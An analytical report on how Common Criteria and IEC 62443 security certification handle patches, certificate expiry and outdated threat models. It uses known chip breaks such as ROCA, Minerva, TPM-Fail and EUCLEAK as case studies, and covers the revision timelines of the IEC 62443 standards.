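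The arrangement also has a reassessment procedure, and a certificate that passes is valid for another five years. Under CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the company that sponsored the evaluation requests the reassessment and decides whether the report becomes public, so a buyer might never hear of a bad result. The European regulation is stricter on this point because the report goes to ENISA for publication. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security (2025) refers to a newer version of the arrangement's rules, version 3.1 of February 2024.

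The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the American scheme, reviews each listing much sooner, after two years, and archives it once its maintenance date has passed (Apple, *Common Criteria (CC) certification status information*). For example, the certificate database sec-certs lists a VMware security product with a certification date of 2 August 2021 and an expiry date of 2 August 2023. Vendors care about staying listed because commercial products bought for national security systems must comply with NIAP's requirements (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025).

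NIAP has also removed a whole class of products at once. In January 2016 the US government stopped allowing two methods of generating random numbers, on which the secrecy of encryption keys depends. Under NIAP's notice, quoted in Corsec's *NIAP archives Products with Outdated RNG*, products using only those methods would go straight to the archive. Vendors whose products also had other methods got 30 days to work out whether they could update them. This cleared out old certificates quickly because nobody had to retest each product, though NIST had first given notice five years earlier, in January 2011.

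Archived products can stay in use for some time. The NSA keeps a separate list of commercial components approved for its classified-systems programme. Customers have two years to replace a component after it comes off that list, according to the agency's *Archived Components List*.

Canada belongs to the international arrangement and has added its own monitoring. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Canadian Common Criteria Program Instructions* (2025) requires a product to have no known, unmitigated security flaws when it receives its certificate. If the vendor has no patch, it has to remove or disable the affected function. The American scheme is more lenient. *Crucial updates to vulnerability mitigation*, a blog post by the laboratory atsec, describes plans in which a vendor commits to a timetable for patching flaws it can't fix before the listing date.

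After certification, the Canadian authority may ask a vendor to investigate newly discovered flaws, and it publishes warnings to users. ICCC's *Little Brother Is Watching* (2026), an abstract for a September 2026 conference talk, attributes this to technology changing so fast that products that were "secure" months ago no longer are. But certificates rarely seem to be withdrawn. The programme's news items since 2021 include only one withdrawal, which was unrelated to attackers. In September 2023, the authority cancelled a ten-month-old certificate for devices that isolate computers sharing a keyboard or screen, after a decision about whether the Protection Profile's use cases applied to them.

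### The patch dilemma

Every security patch brings back the choice that Anderson described, between the certified version of a product and the safer one.

The warnings on the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page show how often this can happen. Between May and October 2026, the agency published four notices about flaws in NetScaler, a Citrix product that manages traffic to web applications. The flaws in all four affected the certified build, 13.1-37.241. Each time, the agency told users to install a newer build (37.262, then 37.272, 37.277 and 37.282) and said that the newer build had not been certified. Two notices about a Cisco router followed the same pattern. The agency that issues the certificates was advising users to stop using the certified version, which was surely the right advice. None of the notices announced that a certificate had been withdrawn.

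The notices do not show whether attackers had developed new methods or a laboratory had missed something, but the customer has the same choice in either case.

In October 2026 Punit Patel, a former evaluator, published *SoK*, a study that sorts failures of Common Criteria evaluation into nine classes. The last class covers what happens after certification. *SoK* describes the patch dilemma as a choice between two goods and explains that the existing remedy falls short because "maintenance moves at scheme speed while patches move at exploit speed" (Patel, 2026).

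Patel adds a second kind of drift, caused by configuration changes rather than patches. An administrator sets up a product exactly as certified, then enables an old cipher for one client, or changes a setting to track down a fault and forgets to change it back. Each change is reasonable, but the product no longer matches the configuration the laboratory tested, and nothing alerts the owner. Patel suggests that every product should have a command that reports whether it is still in its certified configuration. This seems useful and easy to provide, and some vendors already supply such a tool. The command would not show whether the certified configuration resists current attackers.

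Patel acknowledges the study's limits. It reflects one evaluator's experience at one laboratory under the American scheme between 2019 and 2021, and Patel makes no claims about how often each failure occurs. Evaluators don't see what happens after certification, so Patel relies on published records for problems that arise then. Patel's claim that watching for drift is "nobody's job" is slightly overstated, because European certificate holders must monitor vulnerability reports and the Canadian agency publishes warnings. The claim does seem true of customers' settings, which neither the certificate holders nor the agency checks.

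Schemes have long had a quicker procedure for small changes, called maintenance. The vendor writes a report on what it changed and how that affects security. If the certification body agrees that the effect is minor, it adds the new version to the existing certificate without another full evaluation. Even this can take weeks. CCEVS, the evaluation programme that NIAP runs, used the procedure to accept a single new patch level of a product called CertAgent. The new version's user guide was dated 3 January 2025, and the vendor's impact report was dated 7 March, nine weeks later.

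Another weakness of maintenance is that, under the international rules, it covers only the effect of the vendor's changes, not attack methods discovered since the certificate was issued. Buyers could easily miss that a maintained certificate can name last month's version of a product while the vulnerability analysis behind it is four years old.

The European amendment of 2025 also keeps many security fixes out of this quicker procedure. Its preamble lists fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, which requires a re-evaluation. An editorial change counts as minor. This makes some sense because a rushed fix can introduce new flaws, but it means the most urgent changes can take the longest to certify.

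Patch management is meant to solve this by having the laboratory examine the vendor's patching process in advance. The Spanish laboratory jtsec proposed in *Patch Management in ISO/IEC15408 & ISO/IEC18045* (2019) that evaluators check how a vendor develops and distributes updates and whether the product can install them securely. Certification bodies would then give priority to products that passed both checks. ISO/IEC later published a technical specification on the subject, TS 9569, as an extension to Common Criteria.

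The EUCC has its own version in Annex IV. A vendor can have its patching procedure certified along with the product, and the procedure then covers three kinds of patch:

| What the patch does | What the vendor must do within five working days | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Changes only functions outside the certified part | Report it to the certification body | It stays as it is |
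| Makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance | Send it to the laboratory for review | The certification body decides on a new version |
| Fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | Send it to the laboratory for re-evaluation | The certification body takes it up after the laboratory reports |

The third row matters most for the dilemma, because the vendor is allowed to release the patch while the laboratory is still working, so customers get the fix without waiting for the paperwork. The vendor can do this only if it included the procedure in the original certification. A major change that fixes a less serious flaw still has to go through an ordinary review.

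Products that change every week are harder still because, as Patel points out, an evaluation lasting months will certify a build that is obsolete by the time the certificate is issued. One option is to certify the process that produces the builds and test a few of them. Another is to certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. Patel thinks that both would give up part of what a certificate now means, and that no scheme has a workable version of either.

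### Passports and identity cards

Passports have the opposite problem, because they hardly change. In an example from Eurosmart's 2020 paper, a government starts issuing passports one year after the chip's software is certified, uses the same software for three years, and makes each passport valid for ten. The last passport with that software expires 14 years after certification. A five-year certificate would expire nine years before that passport does, and would have to be renewed twice to cover the passport's whole life.

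European rules generally require the software in these documents to pass AVA_VAN.5. Fourteen years is a long time to resist attackers at that level, and Eurosmart calls this problem "security erosion". Governments became more aware of it in 2017, when a flaw called ROCA was discovered in chips already in identity cards. A software update can repair some flaws, but not those in the chip's physical design. Recalling millions of passports would be expensive and would inconvenience their holders.

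According to Eurosmart, European legislation requires a valid certificate when a government issues a passport, identity card, residence permit or tachograph card, but not afterwards. For driving licences, the certificate must remain valid for as long as the licences are in use. Some national laws and supply contracts require the same for other documents. Under those rules, withdrawing one certificate could make a very large number of documents unlawful at once, which would put a lot of pressure on the certification body not to withdraw it.

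In its later paper on chip-based documents, Eurosmart asks lawmakers to treat documents already issued differently from new ones. Under its proposal, governments would stop buying a chip that lost its certificate, but could leave existing documents in use if they had assessed and limited the risk, for example by restricting what the documents can do. The proposal is modeled on the EU regulation on tachographs, which bars a flawed device from sale but lets the authorities decide what to do about devices already on the road.

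Eurosmart also proposes:

- a "vulnerability assessment report" that tells the government what attackers can now do to a chip, separately from any decision about its certificate
- a permanent public record of all certificates, including expired and withdrawn ones
- a move to newer chip software about every three years
- identity documents that are valid for five years instead of ten

Eurosmart's members have a commercial interest in its advice. They include chip makers such as Infineon and NXP, card makers such as Thales and IDEMIA, and evaluation laboratories. Five-year passports would roughly double the number that governments have to order. Letting documents stay in use after their chips lose their certificates would spare manufacturers difficult conversations with their customers. Eurosmart also wants the manufacturer to take part in the risk assessment.

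The proposals may still be sensible. In the example, a five-year passport would cut the software's life from 14 years to 9, though that is still longer than one certificate lasts. Tolerating old documents is less certain to work, because it depends on governments managing the risk well, and Eurosmart describes them as usually reluctant to take risks. The separate vulnerability report is the easiest proposal to support, because a government needs to know what an attacker can now do to the chip, whether it decides to recall its passports, restrict them or do nothing.

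## Were certified products broken because their threat models were old?

Old threat models were mostly not the cause in the best-documented cases. The researchers who broke certified chips between 2017 and 2024 used kinds of attack that evaluators already knew, but the laboratories had missed the flaws.

The two explanations differ in whether evaluators already knew the kind of attack when the laboratory examined the product. If they did, and the attack was in scope, the laboratory missed a flaw and a newer threat model would not have helped. If somebody invented the attack later, the threat model was out of date. A handful of famous cases can't show how often either happens, because researchers pick targets that will interest people and laboratories keep their findings confidential. The best source for numbers is a large study of the certificates themselves.

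### Matching public flaws to certificates

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) collected the 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates on the official Common Criteria website. They looked for each product in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws. The two sources often use different names for the same product, so a program accepted a match if the vendor was identical, the main version numbers agreed and the names were similar enough.

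Two of the researchers checked 100 certificates for which the program had found a match, and the program was right 89% of the time. The researchers did not measure how many real matches it missed, so they treat their totals as a lower bound.

The program linked 362 certificates, about 7% of the total, to 3,114 flaws. The other 93% were not necessarily sound, since the program found a catalogue entry for only 13% of certificates. The catalogue held only two smartcard flaws, affecting 23 certificates, because smartcard makers rarely report flaws to it. The researchers therefore left smartcards out of the rest of the analysis, so their results reveal little about the products that face the strongest attackers.

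Among the remaining products, 59% of the matched flaws became public after the certification date. In the interview *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026), Mariia Bakhtina, who works with the sec-certs team, fairly cites this figure as a reason for buyers not to rely on the certificate alone.

The figure is much weaker evidence about threat models. It depends on when somebody published a particular flaw, which can be decades after attackers learned to exploit flaws of that kind. The most common type was the buffer overflow (892 flaws), in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The Morris worm spread through a buffer overflow in 1988, before Common Criteria existed. Failures to check input came next (487), followed by leaks of sensitive information (349). The mix was similar to that in open-source software. Any reasonable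 list of attack methods would have included all three types, but evaluators at the lower levels don't have to search the code for unpublished examples.

People also have more time to find flaws after certification than before it, because vendors usually submit fairly new versions. So most disclosures would probably come after certification even if every threat model were current.

The other 41% are more awkward, because those flaws were public before the certification date and a search of public sources should have found them. Some may be harmless, since the vendor may have patched the certified version, the flaw may be in a part that the certificate doesn't cover, or the program may have made a wrong match. But three years after certification, one vendor issued a maintenance update to fix three flaws that had been public before certification, so no new attack method was involved.

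Janovsky and colleagues also correlated the strictness of evaluation with the number and severity of flaws while a certificate was valid. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that stricter requirements went with fewer or milder flaws. The last row is for the Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), a package of requirements numbered from 1 to 7.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
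|---|---|---|
| Scope of configuration management | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Capabilities of configuration management | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Overall EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |

Products that went through stricter evaluation had less severe flaws, but almost as many. The researchers call the link with severity strong, which seems overstated for correlations around −0.3. Strict evaluation may remove the worst flaws, or vendors who pay for it may build better products anyway.

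### ROCA

In October 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues announced in *ROCA* that they could calculate the secret keys of many certified chips from the matching public keys. The chips came from Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers of security chips.

An RSA key pair depends on two large secret prime numbers. Their product is part of the public key, and anyone who can split it back into the two primes obtains the secret key. A chip should therefore choose its primes as randomly as possible. Testing random numbers until one turns out to be prime is slow on a small chip, so Infineon used a shortcut called Fast Prime. Nemec and colleagues' full paper, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, gives the formula behind it:

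p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is a fixed number that anyone can work out, and only k and a differ from one prime to the next. M is almost as large as the prime, so there is little room for variation. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long but contains only 99 bits of randomness.

Trying all 2^99 possibilities would still take far too long. The researchers used a technique by Don Coppersmith that can recover a whole prime from about half of its bits. They replaced M with one of its smaller divisors, which left far fewer values of a to guess but still gave the technique enough information to recover the prime from a correct guess.

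The attacker needed only the public key and some rented computers, not access to the chip. Breaking a 1,024-bit key cost $40 to $80, and breaking a 2,048-bit key, the most common length at the time, cost $20,000 to $40,000. The affected products included chips certified at EAL 5+. The researchers found about 760,000 vulnerable keys and estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected.

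This kind of attack was already known. Coppersmith had published his technique in the 1990s, and in 2013 other researchers had used it to break Taiwanese identity cards with faulty random number generators. The RSA key generation function was also in scope for certification. According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, the German cybersecurity agency BSI had certified it as part of a software library, and nobody found a mathematical weakness during certification.

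Nobody had published an attack on primes of this form, so it could not have been on a laboratory's list. But an evaluator could have seen the danger without a published attack, by counting the primes that the formula could produce. ROCA therefore looks mainly like a missed flaw, though less clearly than the 2019 cases do.

The evaluators may not have seen the formula. Nemec and colleagues report that Infineon supplied the library for certification as compiled files, without the source code. But the researchers didn't see the source code either. They noticed the problem from statistical patterns in a large number of keys they had generated on the chips, and a laboratory could have done the same.

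Infineon corrected the function with help from the researchers and the German certification body, and reported that the new version was being certified. It did not mention any withdrawal of the old certificates.

### Minerva and TPM-Fail

Two research teams published similar attacks in 2019, named Minerva and TPM-Fail. Both targeted ECDSA, a common digital signature method that uses a fresh secret number for each signature. On the vulnerable chips, the time needed to sign depended slightly on that number. Without probing or damaging the chip, an attacker could request many signatures, time them and learn a few bits of each secret number. The attacker could then use a mathematical technique called lattice reduction to combine these bits and find the permanent key.

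TPM-Fail affected several Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), the security chips found in most PCs, including an STMicroelectronics chip certified in France in 2018. Minerva affected the Athena IDProtect smartcard, certified in France in 2012. Janovsky and colleagues list both among the serious flaws found in products with high assurance levels.

The laboratories missed flaws that their threat models covered. The method had been known since at least 2001, when Howgrave-Graham and Smart showed how to recover a key from fragments of these secret numbers. The public guidance for rating attacks on smartcards already included side channels before its 2013 revision.

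Minerva is the clearest case. The Athena card used the chip maker Atmel's cryptographic library, which had its own certificate from 2009. According to its public document, the library offered two sets of functions, "secure" and "fast", and the fast ones had no protection against attackers who measure a chip's power consumption. The card's developers probably used the fast functions by mistake. A laboratory could have caught this just by checking which functions the card used.

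Janovsky and colleagues found more affected certificates than the original researchers had. For TPM-Fail, they found six instead of one. For Minerva, they found another version of the Atmel library that was probably vulnerable, and 32 certificates that referred to the affected versions.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether an authority withdrew any of these certificates, because the public lists give an end date without a reason. Janovsky and colleagues looked for indirect evidence and found 43 certificates that had lasted less than a year, which is too short to have been planned. Only two of those products had a known flaw, so certificates that end early usually do so for some reason other than a published flaw.

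### EUCLEAK

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes the case that is hardest to judge and most embarrassing for the schemes. Roche extracted secret keys from an Infineon chip by exploiting a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 14 years. One of the products he broke was a YubiKey, a small USB device people use to log in to websites. During those 14 years, chips with the vulnerable library passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, at AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs and AVA_VAN.5 for the others.

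The flaw again concerns the secret number in ECDSA. To finish a signature, the chip has to calculate the inverse of this number. Infineon did this with Euclid's algorithm, a series of divisions, and the time for each division depended on the numbers involved. Infineon had tried to hide the secret number by multiplying it by a random 32-bit number, but that number has only about four billion possible values, few enough for a computer to search.

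An attacker has to open the YubiKey's case and hold an electromagnetic probe over the chip for a few minutes. Roche then needed about a day of computing to find the key, and he expected better software to cut this to under an hour. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. He also used an oscilloscope costing about €30,000, but thought the attack would work without it.

Finding the flaw took much longer. Roche began in 2022, gave up in the summer of 2023, started again early in 2024 and succeeded that March. After he published his method, the security company NCC Group needed only two weeks to reproduce the attack (Kondziela, 2025, *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*).

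The smartcard points table suggests that the attack was not too difficult for AVA_VAN.5 to cover. With the values in the February 2025 draft, finding the attack scores roughly 14 points (6 for more than four months' work, 5 for an expert and 3 for specialised equipment). Repeating it scores about 9 (3 for up to a day, 2 for a proficient attacker and 4 for the equipment). The total is 23, and a chip needs 31 to pass. Even if both phases required experts in several fields, the attack would score only 29. This is a rough estimate, and older versions of the table applied during the evaluations, but a laboratory that had found this attack should probably have failed the chip.

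Whether the attack was already known depends on how narrowly one defines it. Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on this version of Euclid's algorithm, and he quotes a 2020 paper that described the algorithm as "considered safe" because nobody had published an attack on it. If EUCLEAK is defined as an attack on this version of the algorithm, it was new in 2024 and the threat model was out of date. If it is defined as an attack on ECDSA's secret numbers, it belongs to a type researchers had known about since 2001.

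The broader definition seems fairer. Evaluators are supposed to look for new weaknesses as well as try published attacks, and a calculation whose duration depends on a secret is a well-known warning sign. Infineon evidently knew this number needed protection, because it had added the 32-bit disguise. But turning a warning sign into an attack is much harder than noticing it. Roche saw the varying times near the start of his project and needed two more years, with long breaks, to exploit them. A laboratory with a few months for each chip could have seen the same variation, failed to exploit it and passed the chip.

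More frequent evaluation would not have been enough either. Laboratories had returned to these chips and their successors again and again for 14 years.

Infineon had a working patch by July 2024. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, BSI then issued three new certificates for TPMs with corrected software, while its analysis of other products continued. Roche's slides of March 2025, also titled *EUCLEAK*, list nine more new certificates, all at AVA_VAN.5, for chips that he labels "Vulnerable ECC Library". It is unclear from the label whether those certificates cover the library or exclude it.

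Most chips already in use can't receive the patch. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, switched new devices to its own library in May 2024, but owners can't update older ones. The YubiKey's chip design was last certified in 2022. If that certificate lasts the usual five years and nobody withdraws it, it will remain valid until 2027, three years after Roche published the attack.

Roche still advised people to keep using the vulnerable devices rather than switch to products without a security chip. An attacker has to get hold of a YubiKey to copy it, but can steal a password with just a convincing email.

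### How one flaw reaches many certificates

A passport manufacturer usually builds on a chip and a library that already have certificates. The laboratory that evaluates the passport checks that it uses those parts correctly, but the laboratory doesn't examine the parts again. This saves a lot of money, but it also means one missed flaw can affect dozens of certificates.

*Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) mapped these connections by searching the documents of 5,394 certified products for references to other certificates. A program used the surrounding text to classify each reference as pointing to a component or to an earlier version of the same product, and was wrong in about 10% of cases. Among smartcards, 62% reused components from other certified products, compared with only 3% of products outside smartcards and related devices.

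About a dozen chips support more than 10% of all certified products. The most widely referenced chip was an Infineon model from 2012 that contained the ROCA flaw. Another 77 certified products referred to it, directly or through other components.

A flaw in a component doesn't always spread, because a product may not use the faulty function. The researchers checked 245 references by hand, in 15 groups of connected products, and found that in 69% of them the product used the whole component. They left out the largest group, with 707 products, because checking it would have taken too long. So a serious flaw in a popular chip would probably reach most, but not all, of the products that refer to it.

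Governments can struggle to trace a flaw through these connections, as Estonia did with ROCA. In June 2017, four months before the public announcement, an affected Austrian organisation sent EU member states a memo about the problem. The memo listed two vulnerable products and named the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia's identity cards contained a different certified chip with the same faulty library, so the memo gave the government no obvious reason to worry. The government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with their cards. According to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November and issued new digital identity certificates, which are the electronic credentials on each card and are unrelated to Common Criteria.

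A new certificate can also hide an outdated evaluation of a reused component. To limit this, the German and Dutch authorities require the oldest component to be re-evaluated if it is more than 18 months old. Janovsky and colleagues found that 1% of Dutch certificates and 23% of German ones broke this rule. Some reassessments may have gone unpublished, so the true figures could be lower.

They also found 14 products that relied on components whose certificates were already in the archive. Several were versions of the KoCoBox MED+, a German network device. The newest of these received its certificate in June 2023, almost three years after the authorities archived the certificate of the smartcard inside it. No attack is known to have resulted, but a buyer who looked only at the date on the new certificate would not have known that part of the analysis was so old.

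### Narrowing the certified part

A vendor who learns of a flaw can fix it or apply for a new certificate that leaves out the faulty part. Janovsky and colleagues found vendors who had done the second. The researchers accept that this is sometimes justified, for instance when the vendor can't update the component. But the new certificate may be accurate while the customer's product is as vulnerable as before.

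The sec-certs team also read 25 maintenance updates for products with flaws disclosed after certification. Several vendors argued that the flaw was outside the certified part and gave their reasons in a confidential report. In one case, the vulnerable feature apparently stayed in the product but was switched off by default, and the vendor changed the instructions to keep it off.

Vendors can also draw the boundary narrowly from the start. One network camera was certified on the assumption that attackers could not connect anything to its local network. That assumption was already odd on the day of certification, because the camera sends its pictures over a network. A newer list of attacks would have made no difference, because the laboratory had no reason to try them on the network connection.

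### Who pays when a laboratory misses something

The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, but someone else often bears the loss if the laboratory misses a flaw. Murdoch and colleagues call the vendor's role "a clear conflict of interest". They defeated one shop terminal, the Ingenico i3300, with a paper clip, and they thought the situation was even worse for such terminals because no government body had checked the laboratory's work.

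The terminal was supposed to either detect a tapping device with high probability or respond automatically to keep the PIN secret. Instead, it had a compartment at the back where a criminal could hide one. Criminals were carrying out similar attacks before the researchers published theirs.

When Murdoch and colleagues tried to find out what had gone wrong, nobody would tell them which laboratory had evaluated the terminals or show them the report. APACS, a British banking association, ran the approval scheme and called the terminals "Common Criteria evaluated". GCHQ, the intelligence agency then responsible for Common Criteria in Britain, seemed uninterested in stopping vendors from advertising the terminals as certified.

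The banks' customers, who had chosen neither the terminal nor the laboratory, often bore the costs. When customers disputed payments, some banks accused them of being careless with their PINs, or even of fraud. Without the certification report, customers couldn't get an expert to challenge the bank's claim that the system was secure.

To address this conflict of interest, the schemes rely on governments to license laboratories and review each report. Murdoch and colleagues acknowledge these safeguards. The PIN terminal isn't evidence that the safeguards fail, because APACS had skipped the government review.

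The chips are a better test, because they went through the full process. Government bodies in Germany and France issued the certificates, and the flaws still got through. Oversight therefore doesn't reliably catch missed flaws, although nobody can say how many more would have been missed without it. Janovsky and colleagues think the conflict of interest undermines the credibility of the whole system. They cite earlier research by Cohney and others, who name it as one reason NIST has been moving away from independent laboratories for the FIPS 140 standard.

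Changing who pays would probably help with careless evaluations like the PIN terminal's. It is less likely to have prevented EUCLEAK, which took a specialist two years to turn into an attack. The Orange Book is also a reason not to expect too much, because NSA teams did the testing and, by Lipner's account, the products withstood attack no better than the rest.

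## How does IEC 62443 define attackers, and how is it revised?

IEC 62443 describes four attackers in a few words each, and those descriptions have hardly changed since 2013. The series covers industrial control systems, which run physical processes such as dosing chlorine at a waterworks or opening valves in a refinery. Programmable logic controllers, small computers that read sensors and switch pumps and motors, do much of this work. Plants keep them for many years, and engineers designed many of them before plants were expected to connect to outside networks.

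The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develops the series jointly with ISA99, a committee of the International Society of Automation. Common Criteria deals mainly with products, but IEC 62443 also covers the organisations that build and run a plant, as IEC's overview explains. Five parts matter here:

| Part | Main user | Subject | Edition in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | Operator | The operator's security programme | 2024 |
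| 3-2 | Operator | Risk assessment and the choice of security levels | 2020 |
| 3-3 | System supplier | Controls that a whole system needs at each level | 2013 |
| 4-1 | Product developer | Secure development process | 2018 |
| 4-2 | Product developer | Controls that a component needs at each level | 2019 |

The current edition of Part 2-1 replaced one from 2010. According to *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), the changes include a new structure and a four-step scale for how well an operator runs its programme. The scale goes from "initial" to "improving" and does not describe attackers.

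### Four attackers

Parts 3-3 and 4-2 define four security levels (SLs) by the attacker that a system or component should resist.

| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | – | – | – |
| SL 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

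Level 1 involves no deliberate attacker. The other three levels resemble attack potential in Common Criteria, but they include the attacker's motivation and are not scored with points.

Without a points system, it is hard to say which level an attacker belongs to. Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023), in *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*, imagine a teenager who is good at hacking competitions and has a few free weeks, some free software and a Wikipedia-level knowledge of one industrial protocol. She could break most manufacturers' private versions of that protocol. Wetzels et al. can't tell whether she is a level 3 or a level 4 attacker, and two assessors might well disagree.

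The vague wording does have one advantage in that it doesn't become outdated, because "sophisticated means" can refer to whatever is sophisticated at the time. The controls attached to each level are more specific and can go out of date.

### One zone of a waterworks

Suppose a small town wants to protect the chlorine dosing at its waterworks. Under Part 3-2, the operator divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar risks, and conduits, which are the connections between zones. The dosing zone contains two controllers, an operator's screen and an engineer's laptop. One conduit links the zone to the office network.

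The operator then considers what could go wrong and who might cause it. Too much chlorine could poison people, and too little could let disease spread. The operator decides that the most likely attackers are criminals with ordinary tools who get in through the office network, which suggests level 2.

The series groups its controls under seven headings, and the operator can choose a different level for each. There are also three kinds of level. The target level comes from the risk assessment, the capability level is what a product can provide when properly configured, and the achieved level is what the finished installation provides.

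| Heading | Target | Capability | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Use control (who may do what) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| System integrity | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Data confidentiality | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Restricted data flow | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Timely response to events | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resource availability | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Confidentiality has a target of 0 because the operator doesn't mind if strangers find out how much chlorine is in the water.

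The targets determine the controls. For people logging in, part 3-3 has the following requirements:

- Level 1: the system identifies and authenticates every user.
- Level 2: it also identifies each user individually.
- Level 3: users connecting from an untrusted network also need a second factor, such as a code from a device they carry.
- Level 4: users need a second factor on every network.

The town's system can give each employee a separate account, so its capability level is 2. But the staff share one account, so the achieved level is only 1. For restricted data flow, level 2 requires physical separation from the office network, but the system can separate itself only in software. The operator therefore installs separate network equipment. The series allows such "compensating countermeasures", partly because old equipment often can't support the required controls.

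According to IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), which is part 3-3, the achieved level comes from checking the design for completeness against the list of required controls. An achieved level of 2 therefore means that the level 2 controls are present, but it does not necessarily mean that anyone has tried to break in using simple means and generic skills.

### What can change without a new edition

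A year later, hackers who know this make of controller disrupt a waterworks in another country. The town can reassess its risks the next day and raise the target for logging in from 2 to 3. Remote users would then need a second factor. No committee has to vote on the change, and the new assessment can consider any kind of attacker, including one who uses AI.

Part 4-1 also requires developers to keep a threat model for each product, review it at least once a year after release, and update it when new threats appear, even if the design hasn't changed. On paper, this is faster than anything in Common Criteria, because developers can respond to new threats without waiting for a standard to be redrafted.

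In practice, a threat model under IEC 62443 depends on how much the operator and the developer know about attackers, and a small waterworks may not know much. The series doesn't supply a shared list of attacks like the one JHAS keeps for smartcards. Outsiders usually can't see a company's threat model or tell when it last changed.

The list of controls for each level is fixed until the committee revises it. If the town raises its target to 3, it gets the level 3 list from 2013. The committee based that list partly on the third revision of NIST's catalogue of security controls, which dates from 2009. NIST has revised the catalogue twice since then.

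Attackers at every level have improved. A guide from ISASecure, the best-known certification scheme for the series, acknowledges that attackers' "means, resources, skills and motivation" have significantly increased. Those four terms define the levels. An attacker with "simple means" can now do more than in 2013, but the level 2 controls for systems have not changed. An operator can compensate by aiming one level higher, unless it already targets level 4.

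The controls may age more slowly than this suggests, because they specify what a system must do but not how. Part 3-3 can require encryption without naming a method that somebody later breaks. But CISO2CISO's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024), a reposted white paper, points out that some level 1 controls are so generic that a supplier can meet them in outdated ways. Making level 2 the minimum, as the title proposes, would raise the standard of products without changing the text.

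### The drafts of 2025 and 2026

Part 3-3 is still in its first edition. The committee promised to leave it unchanged until a "stability date", listed in IEC's catalogue as 2024, and then to reconfirm, withdraw, replace or amend it. European drafts from March 2026 still refer to the existing requirements.

Those drafts would amend parts 4-1 and 4-2 in response to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements. If the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that meet the standard count as complying with the corresponding requirements of the law. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to want IEC 62443 cited, so CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical engineering, is adapting both parts.

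IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), the draft for part 4-1, adds a section on managing security risks and a requirement for regular security reviews of products. It calls threat modelling "a key concept". These changes should strengthen the part of the series that can respond to new attackers, but the draft doesn't discuss security levels.

The draft amendment to part 4-2, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2019), keeps all four attackers but would change what the security levels mean. In the current wording, as listed in PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*, level 2 means "protection against intentional violation using simple means". In the draft, level 2 only reduces the risk of misuse by an attacker using simple means. The draft defines a security level as a "set of security measures that supports a degree of risk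 reduction". This is more accurate, since no list of controls can guarantee protection, but buyers should notice that it is a weaker assurance.

The draft also updates existing controls and adds new ones. Its stated purpose is to match the Act, and it doesn't mention stronger attackers. The most useful change may be to testing. The draft adds pass criteria for each control, and it introduces a full evaluation method and graded sets of security tests. Assessors currently have more freedom to decide how thoroughly to examine a product.

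A third document, Part 1-6 of IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (December 2025), gives guidance on the industrial internet of things, meaning sensors and controllers that communicate with outside services such as cloud platforms. According to the document, the committee wrote much of the series before such devices were common. Part 1-6 changes assumptions about where an attack might enter, since these devices can open a path into equipment that never had outside connections. But it does not change the security levels, and none of the three documents revises the assumed attackers.

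### Why revisions take years

IEC standards need broad agreement. A technical committee prepares a text, and the national committees of interested countries comment and vote on it. For IEC 62443, experts from ISA99 also take part. The parts of the standard also depend on each other, so one change can require several others. The component controls in 4-2 derive from the system controls in 3-3, and the new version of 4-2 needs the new version of 4-1 as a reference.

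The amendment to part 4-2 shows how the time adds up:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Current edition | 2019 |
| Cyber Resilience Act adopted | 2024 |
| 193-page draft sent to the members of CENELEC, in three languages | March 2026 |
| Deadline for comments | 5 June 2026 |
| Planned publication | 8 August 2027 |
| Most of the Act's duties for manufacturers begin | 11 December 2027 |
| Last date for withdrawing conflicting national standards, as proposed | August 2030 |

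If the schedule holds, manufacturers will have four months between the final text and the legal deadline. A committee that needs this long even under pressure from a legal deadline would probably not move faster because of a new attack method.

Revising the standard slowly makes sense, because a supplier may need years to build a new security control into a controller, and a plant can't replace its equipment every time the standard changes. The IEC also has a faster route, the "publicly available specification", which it used for part 1-6. This kind of document needs less agreement, but the IEC withdraws it automatically after four years. The deadline is useful because someone has to return to the subject.

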